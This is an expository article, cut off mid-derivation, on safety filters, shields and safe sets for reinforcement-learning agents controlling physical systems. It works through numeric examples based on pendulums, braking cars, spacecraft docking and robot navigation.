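# Safety filters for reinforcement learning agents in continuous control

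## What a safety filter does, and how PPO learns continuous control

A safety filter sits between a learning agent and the machine the agent controls. It checks each action the agent proposes, passes safe actions on unchanged and alters the others before they reach the motors. Aerospace engineers call this run time assurance (RTA).

Reinforcement learning needs a safety filter because the agent gets no instructions, only a numerical reward for what it does, so it has to try actions without knowing where they lead. A bad action that would be harmless in a video game may destroy a real machine. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. Some of the motions it could try would damage the arm or the plant around it, or hurt people working nearby. Learning also takes many tries. *High-Dimensional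 Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) reports that simulated two-legged robots needed the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time to learn to run and to get up off the ground.

Most training therefore happens in simulation, but the finished policy can still behave badly when it moves to hardware, according to Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Even with exploration switched off, an agent that always picks the action it currently rates best may still pick an unsafe one, according to Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

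### The learning problem

A simple example of continuous control is a pendulum, a rod on a hinge that a motor has to hold upright. Its *state* $s$ is the angle from vertical and the angular velocity. At every time step the controller picks an *action* $a$, in this case a torque. The control is continuous because the torque can take any value between the motor's limits, unlike a choice among the buttons of a game. The laws of physics then determine the next state, and a formula gives the *reward* $r$, for instance minus the squared angle, minus a small penalty for torque. With this formula, the highest possible reward is zero, when the rod is upright and the motor is idle.

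The *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The return matters more than the immediate reward because a torque that earns a high reward at one step may leave the rod moving too fast to catch.

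### How PPO changes the policy

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. People still use PPO, and Lee (2026) writes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that on-policy methods like it are often a practical default for robots, at least where a simulator can run many copies of the task in parallel.

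The policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. It takes in the state and outputs the mean $\mu$ of a Gaussian distribution over actions with standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent draws its torque at random from this distribution, which is how it explores. For example, if $\mu = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, it might draw a torque of 0.7.

To make that torque more or less likely in future, PPO uses the *score*, the gradient of the log-probability of the action, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. For a Gaussian, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which in the example is 0.5 divided by 0.25, or 2. This is positive, so raising the mean would make a torque of 0.7 more likely. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the network's parameters.

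Whether to raise it depends on how the action turned out. A *policy gradient method* takes the score of each action, written $z_t$ for the action at step $t$, weights it by an estimate $\hat A_t$ of how good that action was, and averages over the $N$ time steps in a batch of experience:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\, z_t$$

This formula doesn't require a derivative of the pendulum's physics. The physics does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out, as Lee shows term by term. PPO can therefore learn from a simulator without access to its equations, even if the simulator includes a safety filter, though the filter changes which action each reward belongs to.

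The weight $\hat A_t$ estimates the *advantage*: the expected return after taking this action in this state, minus the expected return from the state under the policy's usual behavior. To estimate it, PPO trains a second network, the critic, which predicts the value $V(s)$ of a state. After each step one can compare the prediction with what happened:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

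Suppose the critic's value estimate is −10 for the pendulum's current state and −9 for the next state, and the reward for the step is −0.5. Then $\delta_t$ is −0.5 − 8.91 + 10 = 0.59, so the action turned out somewhat better than expected.

That is only as good as the critic, and early in training the critic is poor. The opposite approach ignores its forecasts and adds up the rewards the agent really collected until the end of the episode. This avoids the critic's errors but brings in a lot of noise, because everything that happened afterwards gets mixed into the verdict on one torque. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, sits between the two:

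$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the first comparison counts. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum becomes the actual discounted return minus $V(s_t)$. The PPO experiments used $\lambda = 0.95$ with $\gamma = 0.99$, so the comparison ten steps later still carries about 54 percent of the weight of the first. Bias is worse than noise, because more data reduces noise, but bias can lead training to a poor policy however much data there is.

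What remains is the size of the step. A batch of experience describes the policy that collected it, and if the policy changes a lot, the batch no longer says much about it. PPO tracks the change through the *probability ratio* $\rho_t$, the probability density of the stored action under the new policy divided by its density under the old one. It starts at 1. PPO then maximizes

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

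where the clip function cuts the ratio off at $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, typically 0.8 and 1.2. Take an action with an advantage of 2. Making it likelier improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2 and the term stands at 2.4; after that the term is flat and this sample stops pushing. For an action with a negative advantage the push stops at 0.8. The minimum is there for updates that went the wrong way. If an action with advantage −2 has become likelier, with a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped term is −3 and the clipped one −2.4. The minimum keeps the −3, so the gradient goes on pushing that action's probability back down.

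In their robot benchmark, Schulman and colleagues collected 2,048 time steps at a time, trained on them for ten passes in minibatches of 64, then discarded them and collected new ones. PPO with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82 across seven simulated tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without clipping or any other limit on the policy update, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

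*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents SAC, an algorithm that learns from past experience stored in a buffer, whereas PPO needs fresh samples from the current policy. SAC's critic learns the value of state-action pairs, and its objective adds a bonus for keeping the policy random.

None of these mechanisms keeps the pendulum safe. Clipping limits how strongly one batch can push the policy, but it doesn't limit how far the rod swings, and Lee explicitly warns that it is not a safety filter. Sampling torques from a Gaussian adds another risk. Suppose the mean torque is safe but any torque more than three standard deviations from it would do damage. A Gaussian sample falls that far from the mean 0.27 percent of the time, so a batch of 2,048 steps would include five or six damaging torques on average.

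### Two meanings of "safe"

The simplest way to discourage damage is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever damage occurs. The size of the penalty, which somebody has to choose, sets the trade-off between safety and performance. Tangri and Calliess (2026) observe in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that tuning the penalty may take too many resources, while guessing it in advance may leave the agent unsafe or unable to learn.

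The *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two apart. Next to the reward, each step carries a cost $c_t$, and the policy must maximize the expected return while its expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

Lagrangian methods maximize the return minus a penalty, $\nu\,(J_C - d)$. They adjust the weight $\nu$ automatically, raising it as long as the cost $J_C$ exceeds the budget $d$. The policy may end up within budget, but Tangri and Calliess note that these methods do not bound the violations during training.

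Constrained policy optimization, the method of Achiam and colleagues, was built to supply one. Each update may move the policy only a limited distance $\delta$, and the estimated cost after the move has to fit the budget. The true expected cost can then exceed $d$ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old. This is a real guarantee, but a loose one. Put in $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ and the factor in front of $\epsilon_C$ comes to 1,400.

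Even with a tighter bound, the deeper problem would remain that the budget limits only the average cost. Suppose the pendulum must stay within half a radian of vertical, each time step outside costs 1, episodes last 1,000 steps, and the budget is an average cost of 5 per episode, ignoring discounting for now. One policy goes slightly over the limit for five steps in every episode. Another stays within the limit in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the other it drops the rod and leaves it hanging for 500 steps. Both have an average cost of exactly 5, so both satisfy the constraint, even though the second would break 100 hinges in 10,000 episodes if each drop broke the hinge.

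Discounting makes the problem worse. With $\gamma = 0.99$ on the costs, a rod that falls at step 500 and stays down until the end adds about 0.65 to that episode's cost, instead of 500 without discounting. This can be easy to miss from the wording in the literature. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a popular "state constraint" for robots that must avoid unsafe states, but the constraint's formula only keeps the expected, discounted count of visits to those states below a threshold.

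Tangri and Calliess limit the probability of a bad episode instead of the average cost, and in their main experiments they allow 2 percent of episodes to exceed the cost limit. The policy that drops its rod once in 100 episodes would pass. Lowering the allowance helps in principle, but failures then become too rare to measure. If one episode in 1,000 fails and a batch holds 100 episodes, about nine batches in ten contain no failures, and counting failures in those batches teaches the agent nothing. Their method instead uses the mean and variance of the cost, with an inequality that holds for any distribution. Assuming a Gaussian distribution would be a mistake. On their simulated four-legged robot, assuming one gave a predicted failure rate of around one in a billion, but the real rate was two million times higher.

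The other meaning of "safe" involves no averaging over episodes. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the cost of every single transition to stay below its limit. Their example is a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A good record with earlier glasses does not help the one on the floor. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write the same demand as a probability: with $\mathcal F$ the set of failure states,

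$$\Pr\left[s_t \notin \mathcal F \text{ for all } t\right] = 1$$

A constraint that must hold at every step is formally the budget formulation with the budget set to zero, but the two lead to different methods in practice. No finite number of trials can distinguish a failure rate of zero from a very small one, so enforcing an every-step constraint requires knowledge of the machine.

An absolute guarantee also depends on an assumption about disturbances. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that strictly satisfying the constraints at every step is impractical when random disturbances have no upper limit. For example, a strong enough gust of wind can knock over any robot. An absolute guarantee therefore applies only within a stated range of disturbances.

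### The filter as a map

Safety filters belong with the every-step constraint. Formally a filter is a function $\phi$ that takes the current state and the proposed action and returns the executed action:

$$a_t^{\text{exec}} = \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

According to Oh and colleagues, an ideal safety filter must always output a safe action, and must leave the proposed action unchanged if it is already safe. Suppose the rod is leaning right and still moving right, and the policy proposes a torque of 1.8 to the right, when anything above 0.6 would make the rod impossible to recover. One kind of filter executes 0.6, while another switches to a backup controller that pushes left. Both are interventions. If the policy then proposes 0.3 to the left, which is safe, the filter passes it on.

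The rod in that example can be past saving while still well inside its half-radian limit, if it is already moving too fast for the motor to stop. The filter therefore has to keep the rod within a smaller set of states, from each of which at least one available action keeps it in that set.

None of this depends on the policy. An untrained network can propose random torques, and the executed actions will still be safe if the filter's model of the machine is accurate. This is the main advantage over the budget methods, which have to learn safety along with the task. Zhao and colleagues divide the field this way, into methods that are safe once training has converged and methods that are safe throughout training. They also describe the second group's drawbacks. Methods that confine the policy to a known safe subset need a good deal of prior knowledge about the environment and let the agent explore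 less of it.

A safety filter can run during training, after it, or both. Filtering during training on hardware is clearly useful because crashes can do damage. Crashes in simulation do no damage, so filtering there needs another justification, such as faster learning or a policy better matched to the filtered machine it will run on. Running the filter only at deployment is easiest to set up, but the policy has then been trained without it. Oh and colleagues cite control studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, and the system chattered between the policy's actions and the filter's. Removing the filter after training carries the opposite risk, that the agent has learned to depend on it. Oh and colleagues recommend using the same filter in both phases.

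Koenighofer and colleagues distinguish filters that correct the agent's choice of action from filters that give the agent a list of safe actions beforehand. Some versions of PPO accept such a list, but a torque can take infinitely many values, which can't be listed, so in continuous control the filter usually comes after the choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes treating a filter placed there either as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or as the last layer of the policy, which requires computing gradients through the filter.

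### Where the idea comes from

Safety filters are older than deep reinforcement learning and have three origins. One is the simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler backup that engineers trust, and switches to the backup when the system is about to leave its safe set. The backup usually performs the task less well, as Hamilton and colleagues note, but it keeps the system safe.

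Shielding came to reinforcement learning in 2018 from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. To build a shield, a computer takes a logical statement of what must never happen and a finite model of the environment, and works out which actions are safe in each state. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks, and treat the wind as an opponent that may push the drone into a building.

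Barrier functions came from control theory, which already dealt with continuous states and equations of motion. A control barrier function assigns each state a number that is non-negative as long as the state is safe, and limits how fast that number may fall. In 2019 Richard Cheng and colleagues combined control barrier functions with reinforcement learning, as Zhao and colleagues describe. The filter executes whichever action within the limit is closest to the one the agent proposed. A statistical model, refined with data collected during training, estimates the part of the dynamics that the engineers do not know.

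## Safe sets, and filters that replace an unsafe action

Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall and driving straight at it. It cannot steer, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Stopping from a speed $v$ takes $v^2/4$ metres, so the car can still stop in time if its speed is at most $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3 m/s. At 7 m/s it needs 12.25 m, so even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 3 m/s.

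During those two seconds the car has not touched the wall, so it still satisfies the constraint. A filter that checked only the constraint would not intervene in time. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can violate no constraint now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

### The constraint set and the control invariant safe set

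The *constraint set* $\mathcal C$ contains all states that satisfy the constraints at this moment. A margin $\ell(s)$ describes this set. It is positive when $s$ satisfies the constraints with room to spare and negative when $s$ violates a constraint. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall. If there are several constraints, $\ell$ is the smallest of their margins.

$$\mathcal C = \{s : \ell(s) \ge 0\}$$

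The smaller set in which a filter has to keep the system is a *control invariant safe set* $\Omega$: from each of its states, at least one available action leads to a next state that is also in $\Omega$. With $f(s,a)$ for the next state that the model predicts,

$$\Omega \subseteq \mathcal C, \qquad \text{and for every } s \in \Omega \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } f(s,a) \in \Omega$$

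For the car, the states from which it can stop in time form such a set. These are the states with $d \ge v^2/4$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. Full braking keeps the car in this set because the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount.

An action is safe if the next state lies in $\Omega$, not just in $\mathcal C$. Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall, moving at 6 m/s, with a new decision every half second. If it coasts, it will be 7 m away at the next decision, which satisfies the constraint, but it will need 9 m to stop. To stay in $\Omega$, it has to brake at about 1.3 m/s² or more. A filter that tested only for $\mathcal C$ would let the car coast into a state from which it could not stop in time. Testing for $\Omega$ prevents this, because every state in $\Omega$ has an action that leads to another state in $\Omega$, so a safe action is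 available for as long as the system runs. When disturbances can affect the outcome, Oh and colleagues require every possible next state to lie in $\Omega$.

One system can have many control invariant sets. For example, the set of all states in which the car is parked is control invariant, but a filter built on it would never let the car move. The union of two control invariant sets is also control invariant, so there is always a largest one. A filter built on the largest set is the most permissive because it intervenes only when it has to. A filter built on a smaller set is just as safe but also blocks some harmless actions.

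### Finding the set

The fastest test to run is an explicit formula, a function $h(s)$ that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. For the car, $h = d - v^2/4$. Someone must first derive the formula and prove that the actuators are strong enough to keep the system inside the set. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) did this for a small spacecraft docking with another in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*. Their constraints include a speed limit that tightens as the craft approaches, and they derived how strong the thrusters must be for the whole constraint set to be control invariant.

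Such proofs are easy to get wrong. Their proof compares a required acceleration of 0.286 m/s² directly with the thrust limit of 1 newton, but 1 newton accelerates their 12 kg craft at only 0.083 m/s². The set may still be invariant, since the proof assumes a worst-case speed of 41 m/s while another constraint limits the speed along each axis to 10 m/s, but the published condition does not show that it is.

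If no formula for the safe set is known, the filter can test a state by simulating a *backup controller*, a simple control rule such as "brake fully". A state counts as safe if the backup, starting from that state, would keep the system in the constraint set forever. The set of such states is implicit, meaning it is never written out explicitly. It is automatically control invariant, because if the backup is safe from one state, it is also safe from the state it reaches a step later.

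An implicit test requires a simulation at every decision. Dunlap and colleagues timed both kinds of test in switching filters, and the implicit one took 11.3 times as long as the explicit one. They recommend an explicit set wherever someone can define one, but defining one is often too hard for complicated dynamics, which is why implicit tests are popular.

A simulation that stops too early can miss a later crash. Dunlap and colleagues simulated 5 seconds ahead. Suppose a filter did the same for a car moving at 20 m/s, 80 m from the wall. After 5 seconds of full braking, the car has covered 75 m without hitting the wall, so the state passes the test. But the car is still moving at 10 m/s with 5 m to go, and it will crash. A finite simulation proves safety only if it ends in a state that is safe for a separate reason, such as a standstill.

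Implicit sets are also more restrictive than necessary if the backup is poor. If the backup brakes at only 1 m/s², the filter treats any speed above 4.5 m/s at 10 m as unsafe, even though the real brakes could stop from 6.3 m/s. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this type by the set of states in which each stays inactive, which is a direct measure of how restrictive they are.

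*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* avoids the problem by computing the largest safe set. It assigns each state a value $V$, the smallest margin the system would ever reach if the best possible controller took over now:

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{controls}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

A state belongs to the largest safe set if $V(s) \ge 0$. For the car at 10 m and 7 m/s, $V$ is 10 − 12.25 = −2.25. At 6 m/s it is 1, because the car can stop with a metre to spare. In discrete time the values satisfy an equation that *Safety with Agency* (2025) calls the safety Bellman equation:

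$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

The margin over the whole future is the smaller of the margin now and the best margin available from the next state. A computer can start with $V = \ell$ everywhere and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. To allow for bounded disturbances, it assumes the worst one at each step.

The standard method stores $V$ on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the car, with two variables, needs 10,000 values. A cart balancing a pole has four variables and needs 100 million, and a system with six needs a trillion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six state variables, and even small problems take seconds to minutes. That is acceptable for a calculation done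 once before the robot starts, but too slow if the values have to change as obstacles move.

Recent work is easing both limits. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that keeps the full grid and recomputes it in real time on a graphics processor. Feng, Sahin and Thorup (2026) replaced the grid with a neural network in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. They report accurate values on test problems with up to 80 dimensions and used the resulting filter on a physical model car. The network's values can still be wrong near the boundary, where accuracy matters most to the filter, so the guarantee of an exact solution does not automatically apply.

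### The switching filter

Given a safe set and a backup controller $\pi_b$, a *switching filter* does the following at every time step:

1. Predict the next state $f(s,a)$ for the proposed action $a$.
2. If that state lies in $\Omega$, execute $a$.
3. Otherwise, execute the backup's action $\pi_b(s)$.

As a formula,

$$\phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } f(s,a) \in \Omega \\ \pi_b(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

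This is safe if the system starts in $\Omega$ and the backup never takes it out of $\Omega$.

The drawback is that the filter can only pass the policy's action unchanged or replace it with the backup's. If the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s² when 1.3 would be enough, the filter brakes at the full 2. The two controllers can also work against each other. In the docking simulation of Dunlap and colleagues, the backup steered toward a parking orbit while the main controller steered toward the other spacecraft, and the implicit switching filter kept switching between them. Their explicit filter used a gentler backup, which held the craft on the boundary of the safe set. A filter can also latch, keeping the backup in control until some condition holds. Dunlap and colleagues reserve latching for faults and for cases where an operator wants time to investigate.

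### Shields from finite models

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, published at AAAI in 2018. In one of their examples, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, and the valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

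They write these rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". The rule about the level is $G(\text{level} > 0) \wedge G(\text{level} < 100)$. The rule for a closing valve is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big)$$

In words, whenever the valve is open and then closes, it stays closed for two more steps.

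A program turns the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks how long ago the valve last moved. The engineers supply a second automaton, the *abstraction*, which describes how the water level can change from one second to the next. Combining the two gives a 602-state game between the valve controller and the water, in which the water level can change in any way the abstraction allows.

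To solve the game, the program first marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state from which the water can reach a marked state whatever the valve does, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. Koenighofer and colleagues note that the running time grows only linearly with the size of the game. The unmarked states are the *winning region*, which is the largest control invariant set of the finite model. The calculation resembles Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid, except that each state gets a yes or no instead of a margin.

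The tank's shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, which would raise the level from 93 to 99. Computing the shield took less than a second. The shield's states include the valve's recent history, so it can enforce rules about timing, which no set of water levels could express.

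Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible for a given abstraction of the environment. It blocks an action only if the action could lead to a rule violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. But if the abstraction is crude, the shield still blocks more actions than necessary.

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield *preemptive* if it lists the safe actions before the agent chooses, and *post-posed* if it corrects the choice afterwards. A post-posed shield works with any agent, even one that is already trained and has no information about the shield. Its weakness is that, in the original construction, it replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one. To improve on this, they let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

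In both versions, the real environment can be infinite, as long as a finite abstraction covers everything the environment can do. In one experiment, a simulated car had to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The car's position and heading were continuous, but the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. With the shield, the car never crashed, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. This crude abstraction was enough because the car moved exactly 3 pixels per step and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees each time. Its turning radius was therefore about 23 pixels, so 60 pixels left plenty of room to turn away from a wall.

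Momentum makes finite abstractions much harder to use. Suppose an engineer divides the braking car's speed into cells 1 m/s wide, and the controller makes a decision every tenth of a second. Full braking reduces the speed by 0.2 m/s in that time, so a car in the cell from 5 to 6 m/s may still be in it after braking. The finite model doesn't record where in the cell the car was, so this remains possible at every step, and in the model the car could brake forever without slowing down. The shield would therefore classify every moving car as unsafe. To prevent this, the speed cells must be no wider than 0.2 m/s, and narrower still if decisions are more frequent.

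Narrower cells increase the total number of cells, which also multiplies with each added state variable. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states. With a billion states, a robot with 30 sensor readings would have only two cells per reading.

### Checking only the states that come up

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids the grid by checking only the state the robot is about to enter, which takes one simulation. Proving in advance that a controller is safe would require covering every state it could ever be in.

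*Model predictive shielding* is a switching filter with an implicit safe set. It predicts the state that the learned policy's action leads to, then simulates a backup controller from there for up to $N$ steps. The state is *recoverable* if the backup controller reaches a small, verified invariant set within that time without violating any constraint on the way. If the state is recoverable, the filter allows the learned policy's action; otherwise, the backup controller acts. Computation time per decision grows linearly with $N$. If a check takes too long, the filter can safely stop it and treat the state as unrecoverable.

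The backup has two parts. Near a resting position, such as a pole standing upright on a motionless cart, a linear feedback controller holds the system in place. Bastani verifies a region around that position using a function of the state that never increases under this controller. If the function's value starts below some level, it stays below that level, and an optimization program searches for the highest level at which the region still satisfies the constraints. Outside the region, a second controller is meant to bring the system back. This recovery controller can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the simulation checks its behavior each time.

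Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians of vertical. In episodes of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe even without the shield, and the shield only lowered its reward. In episodes of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy was almost never safe, while the shielded one stayed safe throughout. A version without the recovery controller was also safe but hardly moved, because it could not leave the small verified region.

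All this assumes that the engineers know the dynamics exactly and that nothing happens at random. Bastani's proof also requires polynomial dynamics, so it covers only a polynomial approximation of the cart's dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extended the approach to random disturbances. However, Goodall and Belardinelli argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) that the extension relies on heuristics that break the guarantee.

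### A logical shield for continuous states and actions

A shield can also use temporal logic without a finite model. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, presents such a shield, with specifications written in a version of temporal logic that can contain real numbers. For a point whose position $x$ on a line must not go below zero, a rule might be "if $x < 1$, then the step must not be less than −1".

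With several such rules, some states may have no action that satisfies all of them. So before deployment, a program checks that the rules are *realizable*, meaning that for every possible observation and every state of the shield's memory, at least one action satisfies all the rules. During operation, the shield passes each action that satisfies the rules. If an action breaks a rule, an optimizer searches for the closest action that satisfies them all. If the optimizer runs out of time, a solver supplies any action that satisfies the rules, even if it isn't the closest.

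Kim and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated robot that must reach a target without a map. The robot observes 23 distance readings from a laser scanner, its own position and the target's position, and chooses how far to turn and how far to drive. One set of rules forbids turns and movements that would cause a collision. Another forbids repeating the same action in the same place within a certain number of steps, to keep the robot from getting stuck in loops.

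The loop rule makes realizability hard. A robot in this simulation has no momentum, so under the collision rules alone it could always stand still. The loop rule forbids standing still repeatedly, so the robot may eventually run out of permitted actions. Testing does not reliably reveal this. With one setting of the loop rule, the shield found an action every time in 500 test episodes, but the realizability check showed that it would fail in some situations.

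They added the shield to agents already trained with PPO and ran each combination 500 times. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the target, followed by the percentage that ended in a collision.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Partly trained | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
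| Fully trained, scanner data withheld | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The collision rules alone prevented crashes, but in many runs where the blinded agent would have crashed, it instead moved back and forth until time ran out. The loop rules helped a little. Choosing the closest safe action instead of any safe action helped the blinded agent much more, raising its success rate from 47 to 69 percent. The remaining 1 percent of collisions came from obstacles that fell between the scanner's beams, which more beams would prevent.

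These results are good evidence that a shield can protect a poor policy without hurting a good one much. They are weaker evidence about systems like the braking car, because the robot can stop instantly. It can therefore stay safely in any collision-free state, so the constraint set for collisions is already control invariant. The shield is also too slow for real-time use, and the experiments did not include training agents behind it.

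### Recovery with a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli do train the agent with the shield active, and they do not assume that engineers know the dynamics. Their method works like model predictive shielding but simulates with *Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value and the uncertainty of that prediction, which grows with distance from past data. The method fits one for each state variable, using data the shielded agent collects.

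Simulating the backup controller then gives many possible states at each future step instead of a single state. The method approximates the distribution of possible states at each step by a Gaussian and draws an ellipsoid around most of its probability. The learned policy may act only if every ellipsoid lies inside the constraint set and the possible states at the final step lie inside a verified invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

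The calculation uses formulas rather than random samples, which saves a great deal of work. By a bound that Goodall and Belardinelli quote, confirming by sampling that a failure has a chance below one in 100,000, with 99 percent confidence, takes about 460,000 simulated runs per decision. (They print 46,000, which is the figure for one in 10,000.)

The guarantee is probabilistic because the model is uncertain. If the decision at step $t$ carries a risk of at most $\epsilon_t$, the risk over an episode is at most the sum of these bounds. For example, if the risk is at most one in 10,000 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90 percent. The guarantee also requires accurate uncertainty estimates from the Gaussian processes, predicted distributions that are close to Gaussian, and an existing linear backup controller with a verified invariant set.

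The agent learns mostly from short imagined runs, in which the policy acts without the shield inside the learned model. Each run starts from a real state in past experience, and if it becomes unsafe, it ends early and earns no further reward. Goodall and Belardinelli used A2C, a simpler policy gradient method than PPO, because they expected PPO to need longer imagined runs, in which errors in the model would build up.

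They compared the method on ten tasks against model predictive shielding, a newer version of it (dynamic MPS), and two budget methods, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. The comparison is uneven because the older shields got the exact dynamics and a noise-free environment, while the budget methods got no backup controller. The table shows the average return at the end of training for four of the tasks, with the safety probability in brackets where it was below 100 percent.

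| Task | Gaussian process shield | MPS | Dynamic MPS | CPO | PPO with Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Steering around an obstacle | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

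All three shields were perfectly safe at the end of training on all ten tasks. Among the perfectly safe methods, the new one had the highest return on seven tasks, but two of those were ties, and on four of the other five its error bars overlap with the runner-up's. On the moving cart-pole, the shielded agent's return was less than a fifth of the unsafe PPO agent's. The new method also violated constraints early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data to give reliable uncertainty estimates.

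The Hopper result isn't much of a success. The robot earns one point for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward, and episodes last 1,000 steps, so a return of exactly 1,000 means that it stood still. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. They attribute this to the backup, a linear controller whose verified invariant set was too small for a robot that has to leave the ground to move forward.

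## Control barrier functions and other filters that make the smallest correction

When the policy brakes the car too gently, a switching filter brakes fully. A *projection filter* executes the safe action closest to the proposed one, so in the earlier example it would brake at only the 1.3 m/s² needed. To find that action many times a second, the filter needs a description of the safe actions that a computer can search quickly. Control barrier functions provide one, at least when the state's rate of change is an affine function of the action.

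### From the boundary of the safe set to a limit on every action

Engineers call such machines *control-affine*. The state's rate of change is a part that does not depend on the action plus a part proportional to it:

$$\dot s = f_0(s) + g(s)\,a$$

Here $f_0$ covers gravity, momentum and friction, and $g$ describes how strongly the motors act. Let $h(s)$ be a function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

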